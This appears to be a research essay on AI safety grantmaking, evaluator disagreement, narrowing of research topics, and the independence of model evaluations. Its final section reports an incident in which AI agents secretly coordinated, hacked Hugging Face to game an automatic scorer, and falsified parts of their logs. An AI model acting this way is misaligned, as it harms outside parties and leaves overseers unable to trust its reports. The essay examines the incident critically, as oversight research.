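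Managers' decisions to refuse projects can hide differences between evaluators. If managers remove the most divisive projects before publication, the final list will make the evaluators look more alike than they were. An evaluator may also stop recommending a type of project after managers have refused it once.

### An evaluator's complaint

In a blunt post, *SFF is very suboptimal*, a member of the 2026 Main panel describes the work and estimates that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. The post's complaints about the process affect how the panel figures should be read.

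SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours' work, but the required tasks took much longer. For one task, evaluators had an hour to score their interest in 150 to 200 applications, less than half a minute for each. The evaluator read no application in full, and many colleagues relied on AI-written summaries. If several people read the same summary, a mistake in it could lead them all to the same conclusion, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

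Evaluators' numbers didn't always match their views. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7M, and the evaluator raised that limit for some applicants after a colleague objected. A commenter who thought they were that evaluator said the original numbers had made more sense in context, but endorsed the post as a whole. The post also says that few evaluators understood how to value matching pledges, and that several probably left the settings at their defaults. Some of the apparent differences between panels could therefore come from how evaluators filled in the form.

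SFF's side replied in the comments that evaluators did divide the proposals among themselves, using a software tool, and had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200. They had skimmed some 80 more than the year before, but the required workload was otherwise unchanged. SFF did conduct user interviews and planned more. An edit log showed that one note had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text, but the evaluator could restore them all. The reply corrected several facts but did not resolve the main concern. Dividing the applications is a sensible way to decide how to spend money, but it makes evaluators' judgement much harder to compare.

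### Controlled studies in medicine

Researchers who study medical grants have removed some of these obstacles. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health. They recruited 43 experienced reviewers, put them in four panels and gave them 25 real applications to the National Cancer Institute. The institute had funded 16 of these as first submitted and the other nine after revision.

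Pier and colleagues found that, before review panels met, two reviewers' scores for the same application were on average no closer than two scores for different applications. Reviewers who listed more weaknesses in an application also gave it a worse score, so they weren't scoring at random. But they disagreed about what the weaknesses were and how much a given number of them should lower the score.

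All 25 applications eventually won funding, so this was a hard test of agreement. Reviewers might agree quite well about which proposals are hopeless and still be unable to rank the strong ones. SFF's evaluators considered a wider range of applications, and Main and Freedom overlapped more than expected by chance. The S-Process also avoids part of the problem that Pier and colleagues found, because it depends mostly on how each evaluator rates applicants against one another, so harsh and generous evaluators do not have to use the same scale.

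In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues tested whether a proposal's scores depend systematically on the type of evaluator or differ only by chance. They assigned 150 research proposals at random to 142 researchers at a leading medical school. Each researcher scored 15, for a total of 2,130 scores, and neither applicants nor evaluators knew the others' names. They used subject keywords to measure how close each proposal was to the evaluator's own work, and counted a proposal as novel if it combined keywords that earlier publications had not put together.

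Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. An expert can see more of the flaws in familiar work than an outsider, who may take a standard method on trust. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so it is unlikely that experts gave lower scores because they received weaker proposals.

For AI safety, the result suggests that a panel of interpretability researchers might be tougher on interpretability work than a panel of lawyers. Critics of a closed community usually expect the opposite. Such toughness may help explain why MATS's advisors, who mostly rated people in their own specialities, accepted relatively few would-be mentors in interpretability. The penalty for novelty is closer to what the critics fear, but it appeared among ordinary medical researchers, so it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to effective altruism.

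In AI safety, however, evaluators often know who is applying. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) is more relevant here because she studied real NIH committees, whose members could see applicants' names. Her data covered roughly 100,000 applications. She counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Because permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, she compared applicants who had the same number of connected reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent.

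After accounting for the quality of proposals, Li found a small amount of favouritism: each additional permanent committee member connected to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by about 2%. But committees were also better at telling good proposals from bad ones when an influential member knew the area. Li judged quality by later publications and citations, and included the work of unsuccessful applicants to check whether committees had missed good proposals. The benefit of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so barring connected reviewers could make the NIH's choices worse.

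Li's result gives some support to funders who rely on evaluators from inside the field, but it depends on having a usable measure of quality. A committee that shares its field's blind spots may fund work that colleagues will cite and still miss the most important question. Citations are an even weaker measure of quality in AI safety than in medicine, because AI safety researchers disagree about what progress would look like.

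### Separating taste from chance

An earlier round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) came close to a natural experiment. It ran alongside another scheme, Lightspeed Grants, which had similar applicants and the same largest funder, Jaan Tallinn, but different evaluators. However, where the awards overlapped, SFF counted the shared money as Lightspeed's recommendation, so a project that both groups of evaluators liked could look like Lightspeed's choice alone.

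A second opportunity to compare evaluators will probably come when Lightcone Commons publishes its first results. Its evaluators rank projects by priority, according to *Closing the LTFF*, and some of its applicants presumably also applied to SFF in 2026. However, the two groups of evaluators share some members, and some of the Lightcone evaluators will have known what SFF had done.

SFF keeps evaluators' initial and final numbers and lets evaluators publish their own. If several 2025 evaluators released the numbers they entered before discussions began, anyone could see how much they disagreed at the start and how much of the later difference came from dividing the work.

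A proper trial would take 60 random applications from a single round and give them all to four panels of three evaluators. The organisers would randomly select two panels from the people who usually evaluate AI safety grants, and two from equally able people outside that circle, such as security engineers, sociologists and civil servants. Every evaluator would assess every application, without conferring with the other panels or knowing what other funders planned to give. Each panel would divide an imaginary $3M. To make sure the panels took this seriously, the funder would afterwards pick one at random and pay out its grants. The work would take more than the 30 hours that SFF promised its evaluators, so the organisers would have to pay for the time.

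The most informative comparison would be between panels drawn from the same circle. If two insider panels put 60% of their money in the same places, and two outsider panels do too, but an insider panel and an outsider panel share only 30%, then background affects what gets funded. The organisers could then look at which subjects each side preferred. If every pair of panels shares about 30%, most of the difference is chance, and a funder who swapped insiders for outsiders would get different winners but probably not a different kind of research. With only two panels from each circle, one eccentric evaluator could distort the result, so the funder would need to repeat the trial over several rounds with new people.

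## Has the range of research questions narrowed?

Several critics think AI safety research has crowded into a few subjects, which can happen even when grant evaluators disagree about every application. John Wentworth believes alignment researchers have abandoned the hard problems for easier ones, and Max Harms says that evaluations, control and interpretability receive nearly all the funding. Others, who criticize the field as a closed community, complain instead that it never included questions about present harms.

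Testing these claims would require measuring the range of research questions at two dates and explaining any decline. Researchers should drop questions they have answered or found worthless, so a decline counts as agenda narrowing only if selection caused it.

### Counting topics

Ecologists and economists use a measure called the effective number, which is better than a plain count of topics. A plain count gives a topic with one paper as much weight as a topic with a thousand. The effective number of topics is *e* raised to the power H, where H = −Σ *p* ln *p* is the Shannon entropy and *p* is the share of papers on each topic.

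If four topics each have 25% of the papers, the effective number of topics is 4. If one topic has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective number is about 2.6. The field still has four topics, but it is only about as varied as a field with 2.6 topics of equal size.

Critics usually cite a single topic's share of papers, which can mislead when a field is growing. Suppose 50 of a field's 100 papers are about agent foundations, and years later 100 of its 1,000 papers are. The topic's share has dropped from 50% to 10%, although the number of papers about it has doubled. Whether the field has narrowed depends on what the other 900 papers cover.

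| Invented field | Papers on agent foundations | Other papers | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 50 on one other topic | 2.0 |
| Later, if newcomers crowd together | 100 | 900 on one other topic | 1.4 |
| Later, if newcomers spread out | 100 | 900 spread evenly over nine topics | 10.0 |

A theorist could make the same complaint in both of the later fields, but only one of them has narrowed.

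The answer also depends on how finely the analyst divides the topics. An analyst who counts all evaluations as one topic will miss a shift from testing models for knowledge of bioweapons to testing them for deception, while one who divides evaluations into six topics can mistake a boom in evaluations for growing variety. The categories therefore have to stay the same from year to year. The main studies of AI safety research instead report shares, distinctive words and co-authors, which are only indirect evidence of whether the range of questions has narrowed.

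### From philosophy to experiments

A timeline of the field posted on LessWrong in July 2026 covers the longest period. It contains 323 events since 2005, such as foundings, publications and grants, grouped into four broad families. The share of "foundations and strategy", which includes agent foundations and philosophical work on global risks, fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety's share rose to about 60%.

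Foundational events on the timeline became more frequent, even though their share fell from 67% to 6%. The first period has six in nine years, out of only nine events in total. The last has about five in two and a half years, out of about 82 events, leaving aside grants and other payments. The timeline's compiler also warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was researched, and that recent years got far more attention.

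The effective number of families was between 1.9 and 2.7 in the first period, depending on how the other three events were divided. In the last period it was about 2.3, if everything outside the first two families was governance and infrastructure. The number did not clearly fall. But Wentworth's complaint is mostly about which problems technical researchers choose, and four broad families are too coarse to test it.

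The compiler's keyword searches of preprints found 351 papers on AI safety in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. Papers on interpretability rose from 69 to 657, which would be about 20% of the safety total in 2021 and 17% in 2025. The two searches used different keywords, so these percentages are rough, but they don't suggest that interpretability has been crowding out other safety research.

Some older research did lose the organisation or team that carried it out. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, founded by Nick Bostrom in 2005, closed in April 2024. In the same year, MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy, and OpenAI disbanded its team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The timeline also lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, more than in any other year. Many were small specialists in interpretability, security or monitoring, so they probably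 increased the number of researchers more than the variety of questions.

### Safety and ethics

The range of a field also depends on which work is counted as part of it. Suppose safety researchers spread their papers evenly over five topics, and AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination, spread the same number of papers evenly over five others. The effective number of topics is 5 for each field and 10 for the two combined. A funder that supports only the first field will see half the variety, even if neither field has narrowed.

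Two studies have tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of the co-authorship ties they counted, 83.1% joined two people in the same field. The study's figures imply that about half would have done so if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

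Roytburg and Miller also give a lower figure for each field, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These are consistent with the overall figure, because a tie between the fields counts once there but lowers the figure for both fields. Of every 100 ties, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

The divide is less sharp in individual careers. Roytburg and Miller mapped only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of these had keywords from both fields in their work. The published percentages appear to leave these people out or assign each of them to one side.

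The claim that a few people connect safety and ethics research is also weaker than it first looks. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few people have very many co-authors. Better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9% of cross-field pairs of researchers were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

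In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers. They gathered the safety papers by adding work from 35 organisations and some individual researchers to their own earlier collection of peer-reviewed research. A language model scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged.

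Most research papers have no reason to discuss a neighbouring field, so that figure is less damning than it sounds. Someone who has found a way to detect hidden triggers in a model, for example, will just describe the method. The safety collection even includes a paper on consistency models, a technique for generating images. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the scores themselves. Their agreement with the model was modest at first (0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgements, so the check was not fully independent.

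Their comparison of subjects is more useful. People's ability to contest an automated decision, management by algorithm at work, and the involvement of affected people in design appeared almost only in the ethics papers. The safety papers were nearly alone in studying self-improving agents, collusion between AI systems, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. Both fields studied how to explain a model's behaviour, how to tell whether a benchmark measures what it should, and how to teach a model human values.

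Neither study shows that the range has narrowed. Roytburg and Miller pooled all six years, so they can't say whether the gap is growing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at change over time and found that the language of the safety papers had moved closer to that of the ethics papers. Subjects from outside may therefore be entering safety research, which critics of a closed community would not expect. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that AI writing tools may just be making everyone's prose more alike. Real convergence could also reduce the overall range. If the two imaginary fields both settled on the same five topics, each would still have an effective number of 5, but their combined number would fall from 10 to 5.

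### What experts would fund

A narrow range would matter less if researchers thought the popular questions were the right ones. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings.

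Six of the top ten areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so these experts, at least, would not see the growth of evaluations as a mistake. Eight other areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. One was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's imaginary researcher Alice gives up, and several were large engineering jobs such as protecting the keys to a model's weights. A funder with $10M and two years could reasonably pass over all eight. If every funder had a similar budget and deadline and made the same choice, nobody would work on them.

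The ranking is fragile. The study of how new abilities emerge as models grow came first, with a score of 21.25 out of 25, but only three people rated its importance. All three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, its score would have been about 18.4, lower than the fifth-placed area's. The fourth-placed area, monitoring of AI agents, had nine ratings, so its score is more reliable.

O'Brien and colleagues also could not have found much evidence of questions that selection had already pushed out. They mainly invited researchers whose papers they had cited as examples of each area. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 took part. Most areas got only a handful of ratings, and they dropped any area with two or fewer. A question that the field abandoned ten years ago would have few recent authors to invite and might not be on the list. They left out governance and social research by design. They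 also didn't ask how much work each area was already getting, so a high score doesn't mean that an area is neglected.

### The price of studying people

Research with human participants is a clearer example of work that researchers value but seldom do. It includes experiments, interviews and fieldwork on how AI affects people. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Technical, social and governance researchers all said they would value doing more of this kind of research.

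Researchers' preferences about methods are part of the reason. Participants rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks. Both social and technical researchers preferred methods that involve people, but social researchers did so more strongly. According to Bo and colleagues' statistical model, technical researchers still preferred these methods for a serious and present risk, but had almost no such preference for a serious and distant one, such as human extinction. This is understandable because nobody can run a trial of extinction, but studies with people can still bear on that danger, for example by testing whether operators notice when an AI system misleads them.

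Lack of time and money seems to affect what researchers study more than taste does. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated the effect of lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3, and damage to their careers or publication records at about 1. One interviewee lost a grant and had to give up a study of how people's brains respond to working with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These are two people's estimates, and the first study was probably expensive even for research with people, but a gap even a tenth that size would influence what a doctoral student chose to do.

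The gap also distorts any count of papers. If a funder spent $300,000 on the brain study and another $300,000 on computational papers at $1,000 each, it would get one brain paper and 300 computational ones. The effective number of topics would be 2 if measured by money but 1.02 if measured by papers. A good measure of range would therefore track money and researchers' time as well as publications.

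Selection also plays some part. Several interviewees described advisers or institutions that discouraged research with people. One doctoral student planned to hide the social questions in a thesis that would look like ordinary AI research. A technical researcher feared that colleagues would take her less seriously as a theorist if she ran human studies, because they would see it as "woman" research. Such pressure can change a topic before any funder sees a proposal. But it's unclear how common these experiences are, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics together, and the people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in human research than most.

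### When a funder disappears

Testing whether funding decides what people study requires a change in funding unrelated to the quality of the research. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 was such a change. The LessWrong timeline lists $18.7M in named AI safety grants from the FTX Future Fund between February and August of that year. After the collapse, the funding stopped, and some grantees had to return money they had received.

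The investigator could compare research topics that relied heavily on the Future Fund with similar topics that didn't. Suppose each group produced 100 papers a year before the fund collapsed, and two years later the first produces 90 and the second 130. If both would otherwise have grown equally, the collapse reduced the first group's output by about 40 papers a year. The investigator could then check whether the missing researchers had left the field or moved to topics that other funders preferred.

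OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which makes this harder. Many researchers turned to language models for reasons unrelated to FTX, so a theoretical subject could have shrunk even if its funding had been safe. The investigator would have to match subjects by how easily researchers could study them with language models. The field's total output doesn't help either, because the timeline's count of safety papers more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and that growth could hide the loss of several small subjects.

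Another difficulty is that a group with two large funders can survive the loss of one. Redwood Research received $6.6M from the Future Fund in July 2022, but it also received $10.7M from Open Philanthropy that year and $5.3M the next. It went on to develop AI control into a full research agenda in 2023. The best test would be to look at researchers who had no other funder.

The second test is the 2024 withdrawal of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, from several areas. Because the foundation chose which areas to leave, it might have left ones that were already running out of good ideas. An investigator could account for this by comparing people within each area. If Good Ventures' former grantees changed subject while professors with secure salaries carried on, the loss of funding was probably the reason. If both groups left, the subject had probably lost its appeal.

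A third test, which has only just begun, involves a gain in funding instead of a loss. SFF's Freedom panel directed more than nine times as much money in 2026 as in 2024, mostly because the funders entrusted it with more, and not because of any sudden discovery. If money draws researchers to a question, work on concentrated power should grow faster than work on comparable subjects over the next few years.

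All three tests measure the effect of money on research. They would not show whether a particular evaluator's taste was responsible, because funding and evaluators can disappear together, as they did when FTX failed.

### Other reasons for change

Nobody has yet shown that the range of questions in AI safety research has narrowed. The mix of questions has clearly changed, but much of that change has good explanations that have little to do with who is chosen to do or judge the research.

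New models made new questions possible. For example, nobody could read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble until models reasoned in words. Such questions would have attracted researchers even if funders had chosen their grantees at random.

Ordinary machine learning also absorbed some of the old questions. One is how to train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped to develop a method for this, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 2017, and it later became a standard way to train commercial chatbots. The timeline's searches found 25 papers on this and closely related methods from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Counting only papers labelled "safety" could make the topic appear to have died. But companies mainly needed the part of the research that makes chatbots useful. The harder question of how to train a model when people can't tell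 whether its answers are right may not have received the same attention.

The explanations lead to different predictions about a question that seems to be disappearing from safety research.

| Explanation | Papers on the question in all of machine learning | Proposals to study it | Who stops working on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models offered better questions | Level off or fall | Fall before funders lose interest | People with every kind of funding |
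| Ordinary machine learning absorbed it | Rise | Go to other funders and to companies | Few people, though they may drop the word "safety" |
| Researchers answered it or found it worthless | Fall after a convincing result | Fall | Nearly everyone |
| Selection pushed it out | Fall | Keep arriving, but funders refuse them | Mainly people who depend on those funders |

The third column would be the most revealing, but it can mislead. If researchers stop applying because they expect a refusal, the effect of selection looks like a loss of interest. Professors whose salaries don't depend on AI safety grants are a useful check, because they can pursue an unpopular question without risking their income. If they also drop it, fear of refusal is a less likely reason, although they may still be steering their students toward topics that lead to jobs.

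Answering this would require complete lists of applications, funded and unfunded, from several funders over several years. People who didn't know the outcomes would sort the applications into a fixed set of topics. An analyst could then calculate the effective number of topics in each round, first for all proposals and then for the funded ones. If the second number is consistently much lower, and the difference is larger than a random draw of equally many proposals would produce, selection is narrowing the range at that step.

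MATS's figures on its choice of mentors for winter 2024–25 come close to this. Selection clearly reduced interpretability's share of the mentors in that round, but the interpretability mentors who were chosen took more fellows each, which partly offset the reduction. The public proposals on Manifund's site could supply a longer record, but most applicants there want small grants, so the proposals would reveal little about the large institutions that receive most of the money.

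## Does independence change what evaluations report?

People who call for independent evaluation assume that evaluators report something different when the company they examine neither picks nor pays them. No experiment seems to have tested this on AI evaluators, but economists have run one on pollution auditors in India, and medical researchers have often compared company-funded studies with others. In AI, a developer and outsiders have reported on the same model or event in only a few cases.

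### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, though the system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost nearer 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped measurements.

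*Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative, which the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They chose 233 of the plants at random, assigned auditors to them by lottery, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors.

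The table compares the two groups. Its last two rows count readings of one pollutant, airborne particles, that were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 6% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

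Auditors hired by the plants reported far too many results that narrowly passed. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Nicholas Ryan, one of the economists, said the auditors were "more than three-quarters of the way there" (MIT Energy Initiative's *New approach to emissions auditing*). The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. Accurate reports exposed these plants to the regulator's harshest penalties, which it reserved for readings far above the limit.

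Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, and they reported more truthfully when the researchers had assigned and paid them. Picking honest evaluators may therefore not be enough to get honest evaluations, since here the terms of the work changed the findings even when the evaluators stayed the same. The old terms had also affected who did the work. Several of the most reputable auditors told the researchers that they had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because accurate reports didn't pay.

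The experiment can't show which reform had the largest effect, because the assigned auditors got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues think each one needed the others. Without the repeat readings, an assigned auditor could still have taken a bribe. If plants had kept the right to choose, auditors known for leniency would have kept winning business, and at the old fee an honest auditor would have lost money. There is some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

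A parallel trial tested more frequent government inspections. Duflo and colleagues give preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to one of their funders. Recently retired staff of the regulator carried out extra inspections, roughly doubling the number from two to four a year per plant. They found more violations, but pollution fell only about half as much as it did under the new audits, and that fall could have been due to chance. The economists' explanation is that penalties were still several steps away from an inspection. If they are right, an independent finding may achieve little when nobody acts on it.

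The 80% figure may not carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors measured familiar pollutants against a fixed limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement a week or two later. Few claims about AI safety are so easy to check. The leading AI evaluators also aren't cheap firms competing on price, and some refuse fees. But Gujarat already had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of disqualification, and more than a quarter of readings were still false passes. A public register of AI auditors, like the one California's law provides for, could have the same weakness if developers choose and pay their own auditors from it.

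### Company-funded drug studies

The Gujarat auditors filed false numbers. A company can also influence the evidence without anybody misreporting a result, as the history of the heart-rhythm drugs shows.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. The usual checks on study quality did not explain the difference.

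The reviewers in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial* (2017) think sponsors could influence how researchers frame the question, design and run the study, and analyse the data. Sponsors could also publish only the favourable results or put "spin" on the conclusions.

A sound study can still favour one side. Suppose a company could test its new migraine drug against a placebo, a low dose of the best existing drug, or a full dose of that drug. The new drug would beat the first two but only match the third. The company runs only the first two trials, assigns patients at random and reports every result correctly. Both findings are favourable and true, and a reviewer would find no errors in either trial, but doctors still don't know which drug to prescribe.

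Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies drop many unpromising drugs early, and the ones they pay to test in large trials may really be better. Unlike the Gujarat team, Lundh and colleagues could not rule this out, because nobody assigns sponsors to studies at random. It is harder to excuse spin, where a study's conclusions don't match its own results. In the six papers that examined this, company-funded studies were only 0.83 times as likely as other studies to draw conclusions that matched their results. If 90 in every 100 other studies did so, about 75 in every 100 company-funded ones would.

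An AI developer could produce the same kind of evidence. It might hire excellent evaluators to test whether a model helps beginners make a dangerous virus, and publish the full, reassuring results. If nobody tests whether the model helps trained biologists, the evaluation is accurate but doesn't settle whether the model is safe to release. Standards for running and reporting tests would not reveal this gap, because it comes from the choice of test.

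### One model and two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two very different scores for it on ARC-AGI-3 appeared on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the benchmark and had checked that people could solve every game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for Astra with the Standard harness, in which a model retains only the notes it writes. Astra's best score was 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations instead of losing the start of them. The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%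 with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize measured and published both scores, so the gap cannot be explained by a developer evaluating its own model. But ARC Prize and OpenAI drew different conclusions from the results. ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but did not claim that it was artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and the other harness as a test of how well a model does with its maker's own tools. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated. OpenAI also quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who said that Astra had effectively reached human parity.

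The higher number spread fastest, often next to the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage had made this comparison without a warning. Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol on the same harness, but comparing scores from different harnesses made it look like thirteen times. Every number was correct, and readers could discover the mistake because ARC Prize had published both results and labelled them clearly.

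An earlier dispute involved money as well as methods. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI had exaggerated, because, as Epoch pointed out, OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI's funding did not stop Epoch from publishing the lower figure, but people who read about the benchmark when it first came out could not have known that OpenAI had paid for it.

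### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint report on the same incident. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two teams worked under very different conditions.

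| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Records | Its own systems and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the agents' messages, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Questions | Its own choice | Seven, agreed with OpenAI |
| Final text | Its own choice | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

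The two teams agreed on the main facts. OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that it had never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, put the shares of agents at about 95% and 5%. Both teams found that agents in separate tests had cooperated through an unapproved channel and attacked Hugging Face to try to pass those tests.

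The outsiders examined the agents' reasoning more closely. OpenAI wrote that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, which could suggest that they were looking for an answer key. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would not remove the incentive to fool the scorer. The outsiders also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. Investigators of future incidents therefore can't assume that an agent's own log is accurate.

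OpenAI's report contains the facts that reflect worst on its staff and procedures. In May, agents began leaving each other unapproved messages. On 27 June a security alert led staff to this activity, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings.

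OpenAI was harder on its own managers than the independent investigators were, but this is weak evidence against the value of outsiders, because the outsiders had no chance to examine the managers' decisions. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, how the behaviour had developed during training, and whether OpenAI had investigated the incident well. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not confirm what it contained. OpenAI may have described its failures fully, but readers have no independent confirmation of that.

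METR took no fee for the work, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating cuts. They stand by their substantive findings. Even an evaluator that takes no fee from a company can still depend on its goodwill for access.

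A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI alone for the restrictions. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States and doesn't let airlines decide which parts of a crash it may examine.

### What outsiders miss

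Developers can reply that outsiders know less about a model and make mistakes insiders would avoid. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's dispute with ARC Prize a few weeks before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

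OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it was right about what the harness did, and others could check this by running the public games. ARC Prize's later Provider Adapter uses the same two features. An evaluator who made the same mistake about a dangerous ability could tell a government that the ability was years away when models already had it.

Wijk and colleagues also had trouble understanding what they saw. For much of their investigation, they thought an agent's name was the name of a stage in the agents' project, and they did not learn otherwise until their third visit. The AI agents that helped them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive.

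More time and information reduced these problems. On their first two visits, the outsiders had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196, and they substantially revised their report. They were still as independent as before, but they knew much more. Outsiders' lack of knowledge is therefore a good reason to give them better access, but not to rely on the company alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

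The Gujarat auditors were also qualified, and many did good work as consultants. They became more accurate when reporting accurately no longer lost them business.

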